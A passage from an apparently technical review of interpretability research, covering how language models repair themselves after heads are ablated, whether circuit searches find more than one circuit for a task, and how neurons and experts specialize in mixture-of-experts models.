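The change looks more like a step than a gradual decline. The three smaller models repaired all of the damage, and the three larger ones left more than half of it unrepaired. The share repaired is the same at 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, so there is no reason here to expect a further decline in larger models. There is only one trained model of each size, and the paper's error estimates cover only variation between prompts, so the step could appear at a different size if the models were retrained.

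The smaller models also repaired themselves differently. At 410 million parameters, the repair was mostly release. The copy-suppression heads in that model normally subtract about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the full gap, so they can restore a lot by subtracting less. At 12 billion parameters, they subtract only 0.2. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models favor the right name too strongly in their middle layers and then correct the excess, whereas large models build up the answer more accurately. The evidence is mixed, because the excess disappears when they compare the right name with the average token instead of the wrong name. The decline in release means that large models have fewer components working against the answer, not that they have fewer spare mechanisms.

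Tigges and colleagues reported that copy-suppression heads play the opposite role in Pythia, helping performance by lowering the logit of the wrong name. The disagreement may come from how the two teams chose heads. Tigges and colleagues counted only heads whose removal hurt performance, which would exclude any that mainly suppressed the right name.

### How more heads can restore less

The number of responding heads rises from 9 at 410 million parameters to 34 at 12 billion, with an outlier at 1 billion, where only one head responds. Yet the response restores less in the larger models.

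Both can be true because the count includes only heads that changed in the helpful direction, while the measured response sums the changes across all heads. Suppose one head in a small model raises its contribution by 0.5. In a large model, 34 heads might each raise theirs by 0.02, for a total of 0.68, while 60 others each lower theirs by 0.01. The net gain is only 0.08, even though far more heads changed in the helpful direction. Gupta and colleagues suggest this kind of cancellation as a possible explanation but leave testing it to later work.

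One of their experiments gives it some support. They damaged the retrieval heads again and held the responding heads at their original outputs. At 12 billion parameters, this raised the harm by 0.30 logits, about four times the net response of all the heads. The 0.30 also includes knock-on effects in later layers. When they held the copy-suppression heads as well, the harm reached 1.02 logits, more than the deficit of 0.85. Changes in the rest of the network must therefore have made the damage worse by about 0.17 logits.

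By count, name retrieval is more diffuse in the larger models, but it doesn't take up a larger share of their heads. The responding heads make up 2.3% of the 384 heads in Pythia-410M and 2.4% of the 1,440 in Pythia-12B. The 1-billion-parameter model has only 128 heads, which may be why it is the exception. There are 98 retrieval heads in the smallest model and 389 in the largest, or about a quarter of all heads in each.

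Weaker repair makes a group of heads more important together but doesn't make any single head necessary. At 12 billion parameters, the right name leads the other by about 4.3 logits before any damage, so a harm of 0.58 still leaves it far ahead.

The results also don't fit the simplest version of the capacity argument, that a full model has no room for backups. All the Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens, which is about 730 per parameter for the 410-million-parameter model and 25 for the 12-billion-parameter model. The smallest model should therefore have been the fullest, yet it repaired the damage completely. Much of that repair was release, which needs no spare copies. But in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which trained on over 200 tokens per parameter, other heads restored nearly the whole deficit. Rushing and Nanda's account could explain this, since a head that copies names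 in other text needs no extra room to serve as a backup too.

### Rounding the weights, and a second family

Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison with quantization. They rounded the weights of retrieval heads to 4 bits, choosing the number of heads in each model that brought the deficit closest to 0.5 logits. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 0.55 at 410 million parameters to 0.91 at 12 billion, though it fell between some model sizes. The results for the 1.4- and 2.8-billion-parameter models are less reliable because their deficits stayed below the target even at the most damaging settings, with 40 and 170 heads quantized respectively.

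The smallest model made up for all of the damage from ablation but less than half of the damage from rounding, so repair depends on the kind of damage as well as on model size. The experiment rounded only the retrieval heads, but ordinary quantization would also round the components that do the repairing.

Removing half of all the heads gave a less consistent result. Repair declined with model size when the researchers picked halves that contained many of the ten strongest retrieval heads. With random halves, repair stayed near zero and showed no clear trend.

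Meta's OPT models showed a similar trend under quantization. The share of damage that remained rose from 0.41 at 125 million parameters to 0.98 at 6.7 billion. OPT could be a useful contrast to Pythia because its published settings appear to include a dropout rate of 0.1, while Pythia's appear to include none. Gupta and colleagues don't discuss dropout in either family. If those settings are right, dropout did not stop repair from weakening as models grew, since the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model made up for only 2% of the damage.

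The comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout, because the two families also differ in their training data and design. The 2% figure also doesn't hold for all kinds of damage, since the same OPT model showed substantial repair when the researchers ablated its heads.

### Shared key-value heads

The design of the attention layers may matter more than model size. Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that a common way of saving memory also concentrates circuits in fewer attention heads.

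An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then adds up those tokens' values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has 12 query heads in each layer but only 2 key-value heads. According to Venkatesh, most deployed frontier models use this design or something similar.

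Venkatesh compared three Qwen2.5 models, which share key-value heads, with three Pythia models, which do not. The tasks were the Mary-and-John task, copying from random repeated sequences, and recalling single-word facts such as the capital of France. Venkatesh tested factual recall both on the facts each model knew and on only those that all three models in the family knew. The table gives the number of removals needed for 80% damage.

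| Model | Mary-and-John | Copying | Facts each model knew | Facts the whole family knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 (could not do the task) | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The Qwen2.5 models needed fewer removals on every task. In the two smaller models, removing the top head reversed the average preference between the names. Venkatesh concludes that large models with shared key-value heads may be much easier to analyze than researchers assume, and that monitoring tools built on their circuits would behave more consistently.

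Part of the difference comes from how many heads each removal disables. Removing a key-value head from Qwen2.5 disables six or seven query heads, while each removal from Pythia disables one. A single removal therefore disables half of a layer's attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B and a sixteenth in Pythia-1.4B. On the copying task, six removals from Qwen2.5-1.5B could disable as many as 36 query heads, more than the 22 needed in Pythia-1.4B. The paper also lists the five most important heads for the Mary-and-John task. In each Qwen2.5 model, all five belong to the same key-value head, so the list probably records one removal five times.

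### Whether the bottleneck belongs to the task

In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical key-value head is in the first attention layer, and it is the same one for names and for facts. This suggests that the head is more a piece of general machinery than part of a circuit for either task. Every later layer builds on what the first layer writes, so damage there could spoil almost anything the model does. McGrath and colleagues found that removing early layers from their Chinchilla model had a large total effect on the answer but almost no direct effect. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues could remove any single MLP block except the first without spoiling performance on the Mary-and-John task.

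As a control, Venkatesh removed randomly chosen heads from middle layers, which did no damage. This shows that zeroing a head does not do damage in every layer, but the control didn't test whether zeroing any head in the first layer would. A fairer control would use heads from the same layer, as *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* did in one of its comparisons. Measuring the loss on unrelated text would also help. If that loss rises just as sharply, the head is necessary for nearly everything, and finding it explains little about how the model retrieves a name.

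Heads that serve many tasks can still do something relevant to each one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found three heads in the circuits for all six tasks it tested in Llama-3.2-3B. One is an attention sink, which puts most of its attention on the start of the text whatever the task. Another put 47% of its attention on the names in the Mary-and-John task and 34% on the digits in an addition task. An auditor who found that head would learn where the model picks out relevant words, but could not switch off one behaviour without affecting the others.

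### Margins and inconsistencies

The Pythia counts depend heavily on how strongly the model preferred the right answer before any heads were removed. On the Mary-and-John task, Pythia-1.4B favored the right name by 0.41 logits in Venkatesh's test and by 4.21 in Gupta and colleagues' test, presumably because the prompts differed. Losing 80% of a 0.41-logit lead is a drop of only a third of a logit, and removing two heads was enough to cause it. Gupta and colleagues counted 105 retrieval heads in the same model.

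Margins may also explain why Pythia-6.9B needed only 4 removals on the facts it knew but 93 on the facts that the whole family knew. The shared facts were easier, with an average margin of 1.10 logits compared with 0.65 for the first set. As in the voting example, a larger margin means that more contributions can be removed before the answer changes. If so, the model may retrieve both sets of facts in a similar way and only look more localized on the harder ones. Venkatesh instead takes the difference as a sign that standard attention gives unstable circuits, noting that the most important head also changed.

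Some statements in the paper's text don't match its tables:

- The text gives eight removals for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the table gives one.
- The summary says that Pythia needed 4 to 135 removals across the three tasks, but the table for the Mary-and-John task gives 2 to 5.
- The text credits one key-value head in Qwen2.5-1.5B with a 97.2% fall in factual accuracy, but the table gives that figure for removing every head in the first layer.

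The first mismatch affects one of the main claims, that factual recall in Qwen2.5 abruptly collapses to a single bottleneck somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. According to the table, all three models were equally concentrated, and only the location of the critical head changed, from layer 4 to the first layer. The third mismatch makes it unclear whether removing one key-value head is enough to reduce accuracy to 1.7%. Another passage gives the same figure for removing one key-value head alone. The two removals may have had the same effect, or the paper may have described one measurement in two ways.

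Even if the figures were consistent, the comparison could not separate the effect of attention design from the other differences between the model families. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 have different training data, tokenizers and training recipes, and that a proper test would train matched models with and without shared key-value heads. The factual prompts also differed, since Pythia was given sentences to complete and Qwen2.5 was given questions.

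Researchers could check this without training a model by removing single query heads from Qwen2.5, leaving the shared keys and values in place, and removing groups of six heads from one layer of Pythia. If the difference between the families disappeared, it would have come from the size of each removal. If it remained, grouped-query attention would be a more plausible cause, but the result might still not apply to the largest open models. Kimi K3's linear attention and DeepSeek-V4's compressed attention would need separate tests.

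## Searching for more than one circuit for the same task

Researchers look for a second complete circuit for the same task by running an automated circuit search several times and comparing the results. Removing components does not show whether a second circuit exists, only which components the model can do without.

### How a search prunes the model

Automated searches treat the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge joins two nodes when the later one takes as input what the earlier one added to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. The searches look for a small set of edges that can still do the task when the others are switched off.

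ACDC, an early search method, starts at the output and works backwards, testing one edge at a time. If switching an edge off changes the model's output by less than a set threshold, the edge stays off for the rest of the search. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once. It then keeps the highest-scoring edges. A variant called EAP-IG makes the estimates more reliable. Edge Pruning and DiscoGP instead give every edge an adjustable switch and train all the switches together, much as Gao and colleagues did with nodes.

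All of these methods return a single circuit, even when several would work. In the voting example with two components of 4.5, either one is enough to give the answer. ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other, which has become necessary. The behaviour then looks localized in the remaining component, but if ACDC had tested them in the opposite order, it would have kept the one it removed. With the hundred components of 0.05, the order of testing decides which nineteen ACDC removes.

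A search can also merge two circuits into one, because methods like EAP average each edge's score over all the prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit found from the mixture recovered 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on the box questions. The circuits found from each task alone recovered 92% on addition and 60% on the box questions, and each failed on the other task. All but 2% of the merged circuit's edges also appeared in at least one of the separate circuits. A circuit can therefore reproduce the model's behaviour well and still combine two mechanisms.

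### A penalty on overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, changed the search so that it would look for alternatives. They first ran DiscoGP as usual, then ran it again with an extra penalty:

loss = task error + λ₁ × size + λ₂ × incompleteness + λ₃ × overlap

The overlap term is proportional to the expected number of edges that the new circuit shares with the earlier one. A circuit is complete if the rest of the model can't do the task without it.

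On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both gave the right name every time. They shared 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of edges of the same sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points found circuits that overlapped by 18.5%. The penalty also gave low overlaps, between 5% and 11%, on a range of grammar tasks and a task about documenting code.

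The two circuits share most of their nodes and differ mainly in how those nodes are connected. Each uses about 70% of the model's nodes, and the overlap between their nodes is 64%.

Other search methods also gave varying results. ACDC returned different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it tested the heads within a layer. With Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 34% when each had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. When they only had to favour the right name over the wrong one, the overlap fell to 6.4%. Some of the variety therefore arises because many sets of edges can pass the easy test of choosing between two names.

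### Whether the intact model uses both circuits

Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike backups that respond only to damage. But they tested each circuit with every other edge set to zero, and the intact model may not rely on a circuit that works under those conditions. For example, some of Drori's pruned circuits used a shortcut that the full model did not.

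The completeness results also suggest that the two circuits are not independent. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 lowered accuracy to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. If the second circuit could do the task by itself inside the intact model, accuracy should have stayed high. Either some of the 96 shared edges are essential, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit once the first is gone. Removing only the shared edges would help distinguish these explanations.

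A set of 20 searches on the same task provides more evidence of a shared core. The circuits had 929 edges on average, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Random circuits would almost certainly have no edges common to all of them, though Chen and colleagues take the small number as evidence against a shared core. The 11 edges alone were also enough for the model to choose the right name more than 90% of the time.

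Within those 11, the researchers found a circuit of three edges that was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 7 of layer 10, then to the output. In the otherwise intact model, removing any one of these edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. No single edge is indispensable, but by Halpern's formula each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because the answer depends on it once one other edge is removed. This redundancy involves very few edges, so it is quite different from diffuse causation. It is also puzzling, because the edges form a single chain, and removing one should break the chain as thoroughly as removing two.

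The three-edge circuit may itself be a shortcut. Wang and colleagues had found that head 7 of layer 10 lowers the logits of the names it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives no signal about where to attend, so it presumably attends equally to every word. "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so the logit for "John" would fall more. That would usually give the right answer, but by a different method from the one Wang and colleagues traced.

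When the researchers excluded these three edges, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. It succeeded only after they split the prompts by the order of the names. But within each half, the answer is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed by choosing that position and ignoring which name is repeated.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that circuits with little overlap can do the same task. The proof assumes that each edge adds its own term to the logits, with only a small error, and it leaves out normalization. It also assumes that the model's preferred answer leads every alternative by at least γ logits on every prompt. If a circuit's logits all stay within γ/2 of the full model's, the preferred answer can't change.

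The rest of the proof is a counting argument. If a circuit keeps s of the model's E edges, the number of possible circuits is the number of ways to choose s things from E. The proof divides the possible outputs into bins so narrow that two outputs in the same bin differ by at most δ. The number of bins is at most

(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, B is the largest contribution any edge makes to a logit, and D is the number of prompts times the number of logits measured on each. If there are more circuits than bins, at least two circuits must share a bin. If there are enough more, two of those in the same bin must also have little overlap.

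The counting shows only that two circuits agree with each other. They could both be wrong, and the proof rules this out by assuming that their logits stay close to the full model's. The proof also requires more circuits than bins, which is hard to achieve. It counts one edge per head and per MLP block, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ possible circuits. The bound on the number of bins is at least 2^D, so the guarantee no longer applies once the test includes 156 prompts, even with one logit per prompt. The experiments used a graph with far more edges, but the number of bins still grows exponentially with the number of prompts.

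The theorem therefore explains how alternative circuits could arise without showing that trained models contain them.

### Different edges, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with one author in common, reached a more cautious conclusion. The researchers gave Pythia models a copying task. Each prompt listed five random words, a target word and ten distractors, then repeated the first five words, and the model had to produce the target. The researchers made a separate set of prompts from words in each of four frequency bands, plus a mixed set. They ran ACDC three times on each of the five sets in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

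Repeated searches on the same frequency band found circuits that differed almost as much as circuits from different bands, so the differences between bands are weak evidence that the models process rare and common words differently. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5% on average and two from different bands by 36.6%.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added edges found in only one band. The added edges improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as they did on their own band. Random edges helped very little. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

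The researchers also swapped internal states between prompts without using the circuits. They replaced the residual stream at the last word of one prompt with that of a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output then matched the second prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band worked no better.

To check that these tests can detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one requiring copying from the prompt and the other requiring recall of a memorized answer. Ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. The search found circuits that overlapped by only 21%, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

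As in GPT-2, the variation was mostly in the connections between components. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the connections common to all five conditions performed poorly on their own. When the researchers restored all the other outgoing connections from the same components, accuracy rose by 85 percentage points.

Many different sets of edges can reproduce a behaviour, so no single search result is the only correct description. The stronger non-uniqueness claim, that a model contains several independent circuits for one task, remains unproven. Removing a circuit lowered accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to less than half a percent in the others, so no second circuit took over. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results are compatible with independent pathways but are not evidence for them, and that testing the idea would require targeted ablation of several circuits.

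A model can still use different mechanisms for different versions of a task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, difficulty or subject matter of four tasks and tested whether a circuit found on one version worked on another. Of 136 pairs of versions, 43 worked in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. When only one circuit in a pair works on both versions, its mechanism may include the other's, or the two may partly overlap. The 7 pairs that failed in both directions are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms, but they are not evidence of redundancy, because neither circuit could fully replace the other. Some failures may also have occurred because repeated searches can find different circuits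 for the same version. The test allowed for chance variation between prompts but not between searches.

### Consistency and specificity

The choice of unit affects these comparisons too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits made of heads and MLP blocks with circuits made of single MLP neurons, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers selected the highest-scoring 10% of units. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of the prompts. The table gives the results with EAP-IG.

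| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's top units that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Nearly the same larger units appear for every prompt, but removing the circuit for one task harms the other tasks about as much as that task itself. Most of the overlap between tasks comes from MLP blocks, which made up 14 of the 17 components that all six tasks shared in Llama-3.2-3B. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share a block without relying on any of the same neurons.

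The neuron circuits are specific but inconsistent. The model may need different neurons for different prompts, or several neurons may be interchangeable, with small changes in the prompt affecting which score highest. Only the second possibility involves redundancy, and these measurements can't distinguish the two. Ablating the neuron circuit for the Mary-and-John task left accuracy on that task unchanged, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a group of neurons matters. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of finer units, features from a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits activations into more interpretable parts), were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

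The search method affected which circuit was found more than the task did. For heads and MLP blocks, two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 23%, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Differences between published circuits may therefore come from the search method rather than the models.

### A search for a backup circuit

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) removed a circuit and then searched for a replacement. They tested whether models predict a living or a non-living cause as the next word. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as an engineer, and "The bridge was flooded by the" by something like a storm. The score was the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average for several hundred nouns for things.

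The researchers used EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges eliminated more than 90% of the effect in every model, and removing other sets of 20 did no comparable damage. They then repeated the search twice, once with these core edges removed and once with the whole circuit removed. Neither search found a strong backup circuit.

This is a stricter test than a penalty on overlap, because the second search can't reuse any of the removed edges. Its result also agrees with the failed attempt to find a GPT-2 circuit for the whole Mary-and-John task without the three core edges. But the connection from the input to the first MLP block had one of the highest scores, and later components probably need that block whichever circuit they belong to. Removing the connection could therefore disable a backup circuit along with the main one.

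Punzo and colleagues do not claim their circuits are unique, and they say another score or type of ablation might reveal different ones. They searched each model three times, using a different sample of prompts each time, and the resulting circuits overlapped by 80 to 100%. That is far more overlap than in most of the Pythia models, but their method, EAP-IG, ranks all edges at once and so avoids the order effects that make ACDC unstable.

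### What the searches show about model size

Only the copying study repeated its search across several sizes of one model family. The circuit sizes in the table are approximate. The last column gives the accuracy of the edges found in all five conditions as a share of the full circuits' accuracy.

| Pythia model | Possible edges | Edges in an average circuit | Overlap between searches on the same band | Accuracy kept by the edges found in all conditions |
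|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 410 | 79.5% | 71% |
| 160M | 11,467 | 1,410 | 58.9% | 67% |
| 410M | 80,581 | 3,550 | 44.6% | 53% |
| 1B | 10,009 | 910 | 47.8% | 45% |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 2,260 | 38.5% | 14% |

The results become less repeatable in larger models, which Bayat Makou and colleagues consider consistent with a growing number of redundant pathways. A simpler explanation for part of the decline is that a model with more layers and heads has more possible edges, so a search has more near-equivalent connections to choose from. The 1-billion-parameter model has fewer heads than the 410-million-parameter one, and its circuits overlap slightly more.

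The circuits themselves don't grow steadily with model size. The average circuit is smaller in the 1.4-billion-parameter model than in the 410-million-parameter model, but the researchers chose a separate pruning threshold for each model, so the counts are not strictly comparable. None of these figures shows whether any single component becomes more or less necessary as models grow.

Comparisons across families don't show a clear trend either. Rai and colleagues compared seven pairs of variants of the Mary-and-John task in each model. The circuits worked in both directions for none of the pairs in GPT-2 small, one in Llama-3.1-8B and two in Qwen2.5-7B. This gives no sign that larger models divide the task among more mechanisms. In the animacy study, 1.7% of Qwen3 4B's edges were enough to recover 85% of the effect, compared with 7 to 13% in the other three models, including GPT-2 small.

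Training length may matter as well. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* followed the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model through pretraining and found that its circuits were most consistent across prompts during the first 32 billion tokens and less consistent afterward. The model could have developed more alternative circuits for the same task, or it could have learned to process different prompts differently.

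Most of this evidence comes from small models. Results with the overlap penalty exist only for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and the largest model in any of these studies has 8 billion parameters, about 1/350 of Kimi K3's total. None of the models uses a mixture of experts. A more direct way to test the effect of size would be to run the overlap-penalized search on several Pythia models of different sizes, remove each circuit completely before looking for the next, and count how many searches succeed before the model can no longer do the task.

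## Studies of released mixture-of-experts models

Dense models, like those in the circuit searches, run every MLP neuron on every token. A mixture of experts limits how many components can act on a token, which should make causation more localized. Studies of released models disagree about whether it does, partly because some measure neurons and others whole experts.

### How a router chooses experts

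The router in each layer is a matrix with one row per expert. For each token, it gives every expert a score, the dot product of that expert's row with the token's current vector. It then selects the few experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

weightᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σ exp(scoreⱼ), summing over the selected experts

layer output = Σ weightᵢ × expertᵢ(token vector)

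Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and only the top two run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The other two get a weight of zero and the model doesn't compute their outputs, so they can't affect what the layer adds to the residual stream at that token. They can still affect the answer indirectly if they ran on an earlier token and an attention head later copies information from it. An auditor who reads the router's record only at the last token will therefore miss some of the experts that contributed to an answer.

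Researchers remove a selected expert in one of two ways. They can skip it, so its term disappears from the sum, or bar the router from choosing it, so the expert with the next-highest score runs instead. In the example, barring the first expert brings in the third. If the answer stays the same only because the third expert runs, that expert is a backup. Skipping the first expert does not bring in the third, so the two methods can give different results about whether an expert is necessary.

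Without any correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others undertrained. Developers usually prevent this with a load-balancing penalty, which Chaudhari and colleagues give in its standard form:

penalty = α × N × Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it, and α is a small constant such as 0.01. With one active expert per token and perfectly even use, the penalty equals α. If one expert gets every token and all the probability, the penalty is N times as large. The penalty depends only on how evenly the router uses the experts, so it does not train the router to assign each expert a subject. DeepSeek's shared experts are meant to hold common knowledge and leave the routed experts free to specialize.

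### Less superposition in toy models

The theoretical case for localization comes from small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Chaudhari and colleagues gave a dense network 20 dimensions for 100 features, then divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network packed the most features into each dimension, and the number of features per dimension fell towards one as the number of experts grew. Features in different experts don't interfere, because each expert has its own dimensions.

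The paper attributes the reduction in superposition to sparse routing, but its comparison kept the share of active experts at 20 to 25%. It therefore tests the effect of having more and smaller experts, not of activating a smaller share of them. The dense network also reconstructed its input better than the versions with experts, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Some of the reduction in superposition came from storing fewer features.

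"Monosemantic" has an unusual meaning in this paper too. It describes features that don't interfere with each other, whether or not each has its own neuron. For example, two features in a two-neuron expert could lie along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). They don't interfere because the directions are at right angles, but each feature needs both neurons. Less superposition therefore makes dedicated neurons possible but doesn't guarantee them.

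### Cleaner neurons under sparser routing

Herbst and colleagues looked for neurons dedicated to single concepts in 12 released models, six dense and six mixture-of-experts. They chose 58 concepts, including nouns, fractions in LaTeX, loops in computer code and words in capitals. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of it, and used sparse probing, which means training simple classifiers to detect the concept from between 1 and 64 neurons. If a classifier detects a concept almost perfectly from one neuron, the model may have a neuron for that concept, but if the classifier needs dozens, the information is spread across them.

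In the mixture-of-experts models, classifiers that used one neuron often did nearly as well as those that used more. One-neuron classifiers did much worse on dense models, but the gap narrowed as the classifiers used more neurons. Scores also improved as routing became sparser. Mixtral, which runs 2 of its 8 experts on each token (25%), scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 (about 6%). OLMoE, a small open mixture-of-experts model, beat the dense OLMo-7B even though the dense model uses about seven times as many parameters on each token.

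The scoring favors models with many experts, however. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best score from any layer of a dense model, or from any expert in any layer of a mixture-of-experts model. The reported score is therefore the best of 32 for OLMo-7B, 256 for Mixtral, 1,024 for OLMoE and 6,144 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The best of thousands of scores will be higher by chance alone, so chance could produce part of the trend, because the sparsest model also has the most scores to choose from.

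The experts also have smaller test sets, because the researchers tested each one only on tokens the router had sent to it. With even routing, an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 310 of the 5,000 tokens, and a quarter of those, about 78, would form its test set. On 78 tokens, a neuron that is right 90% of the time can easily score three or four percentage points too high or too low.

Some of the neuron's measured accuracy may also come from the router. If 95% of the tokens reaching an expert are examples of the concept, a classifier that labels every token positive gets an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.97. Unless the classes are rebalanced after routing, the test compares a neuron plus a router with a neuron alone. The test also excludes examples routed to other experts, so a concept could have a clean neuron in one expert and be spread over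 ten others.

A fairer comparison would randomly divide the dense model's neurons and tokens into the same number of groups and use the best group. Neurons are probably cleaner in models with experts, since the toy models predict it, but how much cleaner is uncertain. The probes also detect only a correlation between a neuron's activity and a concept, so they can't show that the model needs the neuron.

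### What an expert specializes in

Herbst and colleagues next treated whole experts as units. They showed a language model 20 passages in which an expert made an unusually large change to the residual stream and asked it to describe the expert in one sentence. A second model then used the description to distinguish passages that strongly activated the expert from passages that activated other experts. Most descriptions scored above 0.8. They tended to name narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than broad subjects such as biology. One expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responded to the administrative geography of Iran.

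To test whether experts affect the output as described, the researchers wrote new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts. An expert for idioms, for example, might run on "the" in "the elephant in the room" and promote "room". In most cases, the chosen expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer on each token, so any expert that ran and promoted the word at all would be in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the chosen expert was inactive 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% if routing were random. The stronger evidence is that the experts ran consistently on the sentences written for them. The researchers didn't remove any expert to see whether the prediction failed.

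*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tested this labelling method under harder conditions, with 15 passages that used the expert and 85 that did not. The descriptions scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Always answering "yes" would score 0.26 on this test and 0.67 on the earlier one, which used equal numbers of both kinds of passage. The harder test also required the description to fit the context, so the scores from the two tests aren't directly comparable.

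Lasy and colleagues argue that the descriptions fail because each expert handles a collection of unrelated things. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features and, for each expert, found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had one subject, its 20 features would fall into the same cluster. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert responded both to instructions for C compilers and to herbs and spices.

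Twenty features assigned at random to 50 equal clusters would occupy about 16.6 of them, so experts are more coherent than chance but far from having a single subject. If the clusters are unequal in size, random features would occupy fewer of them, and the gap from chance would be smaller. But clustering by meaning can also make an expert look more mixed than it is. For example, an expert that only closes brackets might do so in legal text, mathematics and code, and so be counted as covering three subjects. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group inputs by the operation those inputs need.

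They give two reasons why one expert handles unrelated subjects. First, compiler instructions and spices rarely appear together, so an expert can handle both with little interference. Second, load balancing may split up subjects, because when a training batch contains mostly legal text, the penalty pushes the router to spread legal tokens across all the experts. The second reason depends on small batches, but OLMoE's batches contain about 4 million tokens, which would normally cover many subjects.

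This result is compatible with the more specific neurons that Herbst and colleagues reported. A mixed expert with a thousand neurons could still have one specific to compiler instructions and another specific to spices. Removing the expert would damage both behaviours, while removing one of those neurons might damage only one behaviour. More experts could eventually reduce the mixing, and Lasy and colleagues cite earlier work in which routing became easier to interpret with many more experts. The two models they tested have at most 64 experts per layer, compared with 896 in Kimi K3.

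### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that a few experts handle most of the computation whatever the subject. They gave three models exam questions from nine subject areas and averaged the weight the router gave each expert. In every layer, between one and five experts ranked near the top in almost all subject areas. These "standing committees" received up to 70.5% of the routing weight. The 70.5% figure came from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which already has two shared experts for common knowledge.

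In a small case study, words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly activated committee members, while technical terms went to varying experts. The researchers conclude that the committee handles grammar and the framing of questions, while other experts supply knowledge.

The measurement may exaggerate how constant the committee is, because it normally used the routing at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts often end the same way whatever the subject, so the same experts could run at that token even if specialists had processed the earlier ones.

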